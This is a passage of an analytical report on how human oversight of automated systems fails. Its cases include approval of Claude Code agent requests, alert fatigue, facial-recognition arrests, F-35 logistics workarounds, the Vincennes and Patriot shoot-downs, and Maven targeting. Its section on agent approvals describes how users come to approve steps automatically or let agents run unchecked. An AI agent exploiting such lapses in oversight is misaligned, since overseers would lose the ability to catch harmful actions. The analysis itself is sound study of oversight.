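In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called a meeting about outages on its shopping site. The site had suffered four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

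Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and it introduced no new approval rule. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to systems that let a user's error spread too far, and says the cause was unrelated to AI. Even by Amazon's account, the engineer made a commission error, and the existing safeguards did not contain it. The outages are therefore poor evidence that AI-written code had overwhelmed Amazon's reviewers.

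If Amazon had introduced the reported rule, its few senior engineers would have had more work. Unless they also got more time, this could have led to the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted. Amazon did add a check after a separate incident in its cloud business in December 2025. It says it now requires peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This is narrower than reviewing everything an AI tool has touched, so reviewers may have more time for each request.

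### Approving an agent's requests

An AI agent carries out a task by itself, for instance by editing files and running commands, but may ask its user to review and approve some steps first. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

Users could approve requests at that rate even if they read each one, because they asked for the task and most of the steps are probably harmless. They also refuse 7% of requests, a far higher rate than the Polish clerks' overrides. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 100 a day, a dangerous one appears about every ten days, among roughly 1,000 that look much the same. The overall approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests users refuse, which would be a useful measure.

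Experienced users often stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. But watching works only if they notice the problem before the agent does something they cannot undo.

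People who are frequently asked for approval can start to give it automatically. Writing in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with an unhelpful error message, and operators had to press "P" to proceed, some of them dozens or hundreds of times a day. They had no easy way to tell when a message meant a dangerous malfunction. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. Dickerson concludes that it is a design failure to give a person no function except approving a machine's actions. The case supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the operators also lacked the information they needed to make a real decision.

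### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Governments often respond to concerns about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's errors, which they cannot reliably do. He thinks the policies also do harm, because an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify adopting a flawed system and can blame the overseer when it fails. Green would instead require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to seek public approval before using it.

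Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that adding a person to a machine can combine the weaknesses of both or create new ones, and they criticise the assumption that it simply combines their strengths. They also point out that lawmakers want a human for different reasons: to correct errors, slow the process down, explain the decision, treat the affected person with dignity or take responsibility. A person suited to one of these roles may be useless in another. For example, a doctor who signs a batch of denials without reading the claims can be held responsible for the decisions but cannot correct mistakes in them.

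A counterargument is that human review can work if reviewers have enough time, information and authority, and that these failures happened because institutions did not provide them. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found some support for this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault had caused the county's system to miscalculate some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information to compare the score with, including what the caller had told them.

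Green's argument is consistent with this example, since he asks agencies to show that oversight works and does not claim that it never can. The disagreement is mainly about what to assume when nobody has tested it. The cases in Poland and Spain support Green's caution, because the authorities in both countries could point to the operator's power to change the result without knowing how many errors it corrected. Requiring agencies to test oversight would also make it harder to hide how much time it takes. If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims they reportedly denied, the work would have taken 50,000 hours instead of 100.

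## Why do operators ignore systems or work around them?

When ignoring a system is easier than following it, operators may rely on it less than its accuracy warrants, and some find unofficial ways to do without it. A doctor can dismiss a drug warning with a click, but to act on it she has to change the prescription or order a test. A Polish job-centre clerk had the opposite incentive, because disagreeing with the computer risked trouble with a supervisor. A manager who sees only that staff aren't using the system as intended can't tell whether they are careless or have noticed that it doesn't work.

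### Alert fatigue

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly. Most of these warnings come from written rules instead of learned models, but hospitals have counted for decades how often doctors proceed despite them. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues gave the same range for drug safety alerts in 2006, so it may partly describe software that hospitals have since replaced.

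Newer figures vary just as much. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. But *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, examined 46,212 medication alerts and found override rates of only 22% in the emergency room, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients. The most common alerts in that sample concerned doses above the maximum and major interactions, which are probably harder to dismiss.

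A doctor who overrides a warning may still follow some of its advice while keeping the drug. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33% of overrides) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). The figures don't show whether they did so, and some may have picked whatever reason would clear the screen.

Many overrides are also correct. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), by Karen Nanji and colleagues, reports that doctors in American outpatient care overrode about half of the alerts reviewed. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't prove that operators rely too little on a system.

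*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm. This is known as *alert fatigue*, and it seems to get worse as the number of alerts grows. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. If that fall is proportional, clinicians who accept half of alerts when there is one would accept about 12% when there are five. However, patients who trigger many alerts may be more complicated to treat, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall.

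One academic medical centre in the review averaged 48 alerts per admission, and staff who later checked them classed 92% as clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, one in three of the remaining alerts mattered instead of one in twelve. But someone had to decide which alerts to remove, and a mistake could hurt a patient.

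### Distrust after a visible error

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to choose between a statistical model and a human to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's performance, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

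Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found roughly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had not watched the algorithm fail, which is one likely reason for the difference. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

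Losing trust after an error can be sensible. If a hospital says a system is right 95% of the time and it gets a doctor's first three cases wrong, she has good reason to doubt the figure, since three such errors would happen by chance only once in 8,000 times if it were true. Her distrust becomes aversion if she relies instead on her own judgement when it is worse than the system's. She may find it hard to tell which is worse, because she sees the software's false alarms every day but may never hear about a disease she missed herself.

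Operators also lose interest in advice that arrives too late. Most of the sepsis patients whom Epic's original model identified at Michigan had already received antibiotics, so even correct alerts were of little use to their doctors.

### Three radiology departments

Sometimes an operator gets a conclusion in time but no reasons for it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital for more than 500 hours over ten months, and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. All three departments used AI tools with good published results, but none of the tools explained its output. In line with regulatory guidelines, the radiologists formed their own opinion before they looked at the AI result.

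In every department, the AI's results conflicted with the radiologists' opinions in most of the cases observed, but only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the results in their final judgement.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standards |
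| Radiologists' uncertainty before seeing the AI result | High | High | Lower |
| Time pressure | High | Under three minutes per case, over 100 patients a day | High |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Response to disagreement | Investigated, then accepted or rejected | Usually dismissed after a brief look | Looked again, but rarely changed their view |

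Lung radiologists had plenty of evidence to check the AI's marks against. They zoomed in, scrolled through neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. When the AI marked three places that one radiologist had not flagged, he examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks took extra time, but the radiologists made them because they worried about missing nodules hidden behind ribs or among blood vessels, and thought the tool detected things they did not.

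Breast radiologists had less time, and they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to spot it. The AI mostly gave them more abnormalities to consider. A normal result from the AI also didn't easily reassure them. One radiologist explained that if she found something worrying, she could not cancel a biopsy just because the software classified the tissue as normal.

The radiologists who assessed bone age compared a child's hand with textbook pictures set at one-year intervals, so they had no way to judge an estimate like "11 years 8 months". They wondered whether the software was basing its estimate on the wrist, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers. The researchers later found that the underlying technology could map the areas that most influenced the estimate, but Urbanside had not installed that feature.

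Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to question an AI result if doing so can reduce their uncertainty, they have time, and their other tools let them investigate. This is plausible, but the departments differed in all three, so the study can't show which mattered most. It also did not follow patients long enough to show whether the lung radiologists' diagnoses improved, or whether the others lost anything by ignoring the AI. The disagreements over bone age may have mattered less than they seem, because published tests found that the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. The tool and the radiologist could often have agreed on the verdict while giving different ages.

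### How nurses made Sepsis Watch usable

Operators who can't ignore a system often work around it. A workaround may repair the system, shield staff from it, or remove a safeguard that the rules require.

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Rapid-response nurses monitored it and passed its warnings to the emergency doctors. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) followed its introduction and found that it disrupted the hospital's existing relationships, which the nurses worked to repair. Nurses now had to tell doctors which patients needed attention, which upset the usual hierarchy. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro recalls that when doctors asked why the system had flagged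 a patient, she had no good answer "because it’s based on an algorithm".

The nurses worked out how to make the calls useful. According to Data & Society, the research institute that published the report, the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules and repaired the working relationships and communication that the app had disrupted. Elish and Watkins argue that this easily overlooked work made the system succeed. If they are right, another hospital could install the same software, give nurses no time for this work, and get much worse results.

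The developers had planned for some of this. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, argue against relying only on explanations of the model. They recommend defining the problem in context, building relationships with the system's users, respecting their professional discretion, and continuing to collect their feedback. Sepsis Watch suggests that good working relationships can partly make up for missing explanations. The Urbanside radiologists did not have such relationships to draw on when they clicked on an unexplained mark. The Sepsis Watch evidence concerns how staff came to accept the warnings, so it can't show that patients did better.

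### Police and court staff who resisted scores

Staff may also work around a system to protect themselves from it. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court for *Technologies of Crime Prediction*. Managers in both places promoted predictive algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Officers and legal staff feared that the algorithms would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely.

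Operators resisted in two ways, which Brayne and Christin call *foot-dragging* and *data obfuscation*. Foot-dragging means delaying the use of a tool or ignoring its output. Data obfuscation means blocking or distorting the information the system needs. For instance, someone who thinks a risk score is wrong can adjust the answers that produce it until the score looks right. To a supervisor, the human and the algorithm would then appear to agree.

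It's hard to say whether this resistance does good or harm. An officer who ignores a predicted crime location may know the area better than the software, or may just dislike being told where to go. An official who adjusts a score may be correcting an injustice or acting on a prejudice. Brayne and Christin did not set out to measure the effect on crime or sentences, and they studied only two workplaces, which can't show how common such resistance is. Their main conclusion is that algorithms move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account. For example, a clerk who changes an answer on a form may leave nothing to appeal, unlike a judge who openly departs from a score.

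### Arrests on a match alone

Facial-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of faces and returns the closest matches. A large database may contain a close look-alike even if it doesn't contain the culprit. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a match as a lead and find other evidence before arresting anyone. An officer who skips that step closes the case sooner, but removes the main protection against a false match.

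*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of their use of facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without other evidence linking them to the crime. This isn't a national rate, because few departments keep or release such records. Fortune (2025) reports that officers in most of the cases did not gather basic information such as alibis and ignored evidence that contradicted the match.

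The investigation identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested. Police arrested one of them, Christopher Gatlin, after an assault on a security guard in Pagedale, Missouri, and he needed more than two years to clear his name. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025), police relied on problematic witness statements in six of the eight cases. A witness's identification is a weaker check on the software than it seems, because the software has selected somebody who resembles the culprit, and an honest witness may pick out the same wrong person for the same reason.

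More cases have come to light since. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess a month later. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) notes that most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software, so the true number is probably higher. Biometric Update describes earlier reporting by the Post, which found that officers often hid the software's role by using vague language about how they had identified a suspect. When officers don't disclose a match, defence lawyers can't challenge it and police chiefs can't count the errors.

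Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* puts the responsibility on the police. That is largely fair, since the rule existed and officers broke it. But the software also contributes by giving detectives a name they might never have considered. Its errors may also affect some groups more than others. Of seven people known to have been wrongly arrested and cleared at the time of the earlier reporting, six were Black. Seven cases are too few to tell whether this reflects the software's error rates or how police chose whom to search for and arrest, and the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups in official tests.

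### Parallel records for the F-35

Maintenance crews on the F-35 fighter jet routinely had to bypass a safeguard because it kept failing. The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which did not use machine learning, tracked each aircraft's parts and repairs. Under the programme's rules, an aircraft could fly only if ALIS held a complete electronic record for every part that needed one. If a record was missing or corrupt, ALIS signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground.

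The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited five American bases for *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). Staff at all five said the electronic records for aircraft parts were frequently wrong or missing, often for parts they knew were safe and correctly fitted. At one base, 213 of 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 arrived without electronic records. At another, squadron leaders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty records.

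Crews at all five bases also kept their own records because they didn't always trust ALIS. One base estimated that it spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand that ALIS should have captured, the equivalent of about two and a half to five full-time jobs. Staff recognised that somebody could overlook a critical entry in a spreadsheet, and that crews who constantly dismissed false warnings could develop alert fatigue and dismiss a real one.

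The workarounds also made it harder for the Pentagon to see how badly ALIS was performing. One base calculated that ALIS problems had grounded its aircraft for 2% of possible flight hours in a year, and another put the figure at 0.5%. Neither figure included the hours spent on workarounds or the flights commanders approved despite a warning. No other base kept such figures, and the programme recorded groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems. GAO could not tell how much ALIS reduced the fleet's readiness. The agency had attributed poor readiness largely to a shortage of spare parts, so ALIS may not have been the main cause.

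The Pentagon chose to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The first 14 sets of new hardware were in place by January 2022, according to Defense Daily, but its *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reports that the software's introduction slipped from 2023 to 2025. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin, which had built ALIS, received a $47.6 million order that included transition work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software* (2026).

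### Are workarounds a lack of discipline?

Crews at all five bases worked around ALIS in much the same way, and their commanders often approved. This doesn't fit well with the assumption, which managers may make, that staff who bypass a system need firmer orders. Staff at every base also avoided using the ALIS training application as intended. In January 2018 one Air Force command formally allowed some squadrons to use an older system instead, because the new one had created an unacceptable burden.

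A practice can be widespread and still be wrong, as the facial-recognition arrests show. A better test is what would happen if everybody followed the rule. If F-35 crews had always obeyed ALIS, they would have grounded many aircraft that were safe to fly. If detectives had always looked for corroboration, they would have spent more time on some cases and lost others, but they would probably have kept several innocent people out of jail. Stricter enforcement therefore makes sense for the detectives, but the Pentagon had to fix the records before it would make sense for the crews.

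Managers can apply this test only if they know about the workaround, and staff have reasons to keep quiet. Officers may face discipline for skipping a required step, and maintenance crews may want to get the next aircraft ready. GAO reported in a 2014 audit that ALIS was causing time-consuming workarounds, and recommended that the Pentagon measure how well the system worked. The Pentagon agreed, but more than five years later it still had no such measure.

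## What did the air-defence accidents show?

F-35 maintenance crews usually had time to check whether a part was safe before they disregarded ALIS. An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether an approaching object is hostile, with only radar data and radio signals to go on. American crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly military aircraft in 2003, killing 293 people in all. In 1988 the computer had the correct data, but the crew misreported it. In 2003 the computer classified the aircraft as missiles, and no operator corrected it in time.

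### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

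In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had reported.

| | The crew's reports | The ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the airliner's own code, 6760 |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and falling | 12,950 feet at launch and rising |
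| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Course | Turning into an attack position | Inside its airway, about three miles from the centre line |

The wrong code came from a radio system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder and reads the code it sends back. When the airliner took off, a sailor selected it on his console and queried the area around it. He had to move the query zone by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left the zone over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, although Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner.

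The crew had some chances to correct the label. The sailor checked a timetable of commercial flights, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, adds that the room was dark and the ship's clocks were set to a different time zone from the airport's. An officer saw the aircraft climbing and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

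When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had either read out the falling distance, which others mistook for altitude, or confused the two himself. Medical advisers to the inquiry proposed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that people who expect an attack unconsciously distort what they see to fit that expectation.

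Cox gives another explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reused the old number for a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told about the jet. The tapes partly support this, because an operator briefly selected 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and Fogarty matched the figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The petty officer also said he had reported range and altitude for each mile the aircraft came closer, which fits the airliner and not a jet 110 miles away. The mix-up could therefore explain the reported speed, but not all the reports of a descent.

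### Why nobody checked the altitude

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in altitude. Each console had a small readout of the current altitude, but an operator had to remember earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who relied on the petty officers. The adviser said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, wrote that the adviser could have seen the truth by glancing at his own console.

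Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, doubted that, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the threat and deciding to fire. Cox records that Rogers had taken the ship into Iranian waters while pursuing the gunboats, against standing orders, so his own decisions contributed to the pressure on him.

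The officers' mistake is better described as relying too much on spoken reports than as bias against automation, which Kahn and colleagues blame for the harm. There is little evidence of such a bias. The adviser said he trusted his team but did not say he distrusted Aegis, and Rogers left the consoles to people he thought read them better than he did.

A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had a simpler system and a better understanding of the situation. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular airline flight, though their tactical officer did not recall hearing them. According to Cox, the frigate's captain also decided that it was an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. Fogarty records only that the captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. If Cox is right, confidence in Aegis helped prevent another ship from giving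 a correct warning.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the classification rules covered such missiles worldwide, when they should have reflected the much narrower threat from Iraq. The operators queried the aircraft and got no reply, probably because its transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise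 a false alarm, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered a battery to ready its launchers but gave no order to fire, and that the system launched because it was in automatic mode.

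The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its public summary says there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identifies several weaknesses. Mode IV, the military's encrypted IFF system, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, and operators had learned to trust its software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq.

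In 30 days Patriot fired at nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. Iraq launched more than nine missiles, however. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews let another six pass because of where the missiles were expected to land. Including those six lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to one.

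The Patriot accidents are another example of the base-rate problem. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but if it fired at nine missiles and two aircraft, 18% of its targets were friendly. Ding puts the share of friendly-fire incidents at 25%, or three in 12, by including a case in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot attacked the battery. An automatic mode would be reasonable with hundreds of missiles in the air, but it was much riskier when nearly everything in the air was friendly.

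The board recommended giving operators more control. That might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, if Scharre is right that nobody had decided to fire. It is less clear that it would have saved the Tornado's crew, because in that case the operators did decide to fire. They needed a reason to doubt the classification and someone to ask about it.

### How the Army and the Navy used automation

Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its training and procedures. They contrast the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, describing the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. Scharre draws a similar contrast after visiting the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. The table combines their accounts with the official findings.

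| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis after the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Generic threats and trust in the software | Team practice at making decisions under stress |
| Settings | Largely automatic | From manual to automatic, under rules the captain approves |
| Authority | The crew could intervene, but had little time and information | The captain decides how much to automate, and a switch can block every launch |
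| Feedback from crews | Known identification faults went unrepaired | A research programme studied how crews make decisions, and software updates have recently become more continuous |

The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, began in 1990 in response to the *Vincennes* shootdown. Fogarty had recommended studying stress among crews of such ships and adding an option to show altitude on the large screens.

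Scharre infers that a well-trained organisation can run a highly automated weapon safely if its people stay closely involved and practise constantly. He takes the Army's experience as a sign of how hard this is. Both inferences are plausible, and the Defense Science Board's criticism of Patriot supports the second. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference in safety came from training or settings, because the two services had different jobs. A Patriot crew defending against ballistic missiles has to react very quickly, which is a good reason to automate. Aegis crews can practise on the civilian and military aircraft they track during ordinary patrols. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked in similar conditions, which neither Kahn and colleagues nor Scharre has.

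Human control did not save Flight 655 either. Rogers had the final say and turned the firing key himself. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that accidents can still happen, especially when people are under stress. In December 2024, a month after they published, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived.

### Touch-screen steering on the *John S. McCain*

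The Navy also had trouble with a much more ordinary system. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned suddenly to the left near Singapore and collided with an oil tanker, killing ten sailors.

The crew steered the ship and controlled its engines through touch screens. About an hour earlier, according to Ding, the captain had put the system into a backup mode that removed safeguards and let several stations take control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that sailors had mistakenly transferred steering to another station and thought they had lost it. When they tried to slow down, they slowed only one of the two propellers, which turned the ship further to the left. The NTSB concluded that the touch-screen design made such errors more likely. The crew was also very tired and had too little training on the system.

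Ding reports that operators regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing course by accident. The captain often used the backup mode, partly because he had not understood some of the automated functions during sea trials. This workaround made the ship less safe. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles.

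The *McCain* also carried Aegis. The Navy may have trained its missile operators well, but it had not taken the same care in training the sailors who steered the ship.

### Ding's case against procurement

Ding argues that all these accidents originated years earlier, when the military bought the software. Contractors followed a *waterfall* process, in which they agreed the requirements with the military and then designed, built, tested and delivered the system. Operators tried it only near the end, when major changes were too expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing displays and to hide faults that only real use would expose.

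His best evidence concerns the altitude display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the technology. In the 1970s he pushed for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but Aegis went to sea without one. Jaffe recalls that the Navy gave its comments on the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Later events could have affected his memory, but GAO finished the interviews for its report on Aegis testing months before the shoot-down. The report, published three weeks after the shoot-down, found that test crews could work out roughly when a simulated threat would appear and from which direction.

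Ding's account also fits Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado. According to Scharre, tests had shown that the software could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not fix the problem or cover it in crew training. Ding is less persuasive when he blames Patriot's contractor for the identification failures. The Defense Science Board says the problems with identification and shared information went beyond Patriot. The Tornado's transponder had also lost power, and earlier advice from Patriot crews would not have restored it.

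The bigger difficulty is that the waterfall process was standard. It can help explain why Aegis displays were hard to read, but not why the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner when other ships with systems bought in much the same way did not. Ding's one contrasting case is the flight-planning software the US Air Force used during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. This shows that such a team can repair software quickly, but one mission without an accident is little evidence that the software was safe. The risks were also smaller, since a planning error might have left a plane without refuelling support and forced it to land elsewhere.

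### What the older theories explain

Perrow's normal accident theory, which attributes accidents to complexity and tight coupling, fits the false F-14 report well. A query zone left in the wrong place, unusual weather, a military aircraft at a shared airport, a late departure and a gun battle together made the mistake convincing. The false missile tracks in Iraq also came from an interaction that designers would have struggled to foresee. But the theory can make such accidents look more inevitable than they were. Fogarty recommended making the query zone follow the selected aircraft, which would have removed one of these causes. The theory also does little to explain faults that people already knew about, such as those in Mode IV.

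High-reliability theory, which emphasises training and attention to small failures, explains the *McCain* accident well. Its sailors were tired and poorly trained, and nobody acted on complaints about the touch screens. The theory explains the *Vincennes* less well. The Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings, and its officers deferred to the specialists at the consoles, as the theory recommends. A defender of the theory could reply that the crew was less reliable than it looked. The ship had missed two exercises because it deployed early, and the officer coordinating its air defence had not completed his formal qualification. Crist thought this officer's inexperience removed a second check on the petty officers' reports.

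These explanations can all be true of the same accident. Ding can explain why the descent was hard to check, while high-reliability theory focuses on the officers who didn't check it. Normal accident theory better explains why they believed they were facing an F-14. Ding's explanation is more useful in practice to a buyer, because an institution can't prevent complicated situations from arising, but it can let operators test a display under pressure before it approves the design.

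### Which lessons depend on written rules

Aegis, Patriot and the *McCain*'s steering system followed rules written by people and did not use machine learning. Ding argues that their history still applies to military AI because military AI will also be software. The argument holds for the human side of these accidents. Even if a learned model had labelled the aircraft, Rogers would have needed to see whether it was climbing, and the captain of the *Sides* would have needed a reason to speak up.

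Ding's remedy of frequent updates carries over less easily to systems that learn from data. After the Tornado inquiry, engineers could narrow the rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile. If they instead had to retrain a classifier on more radar tracks of friendly aircraft, they would need to check that it had not become worse at recognising real missiles. Frequent updates would therefore require frequent retesting, and crews would have to relearn when to doubt the system.

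## What has gone wrong in AI-assisted targeting and intelligence?

Unlike the captain of the *Vincennes*, who had less than four minutes to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, American planners had days to check their targets before the attack on Iran in February 2026. The attack still hit a building that had been a school for years. The planners were using the Maven Smart System, which includes machine learning, and officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say some staff relied on it too much. Other accounts blame old records and the people who failed to check them. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous sources.

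### What Maven does and who decides

Maven, a program made by the American software company Palantir, combines images, documents and readings from drones, radar and other sensors to help staff choose targets, plan logistics and follow a battle, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence*. American, NATO and Ukrainian forces use it. During the war with Iran, it contained Anthropic's language model Claude, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports. US Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

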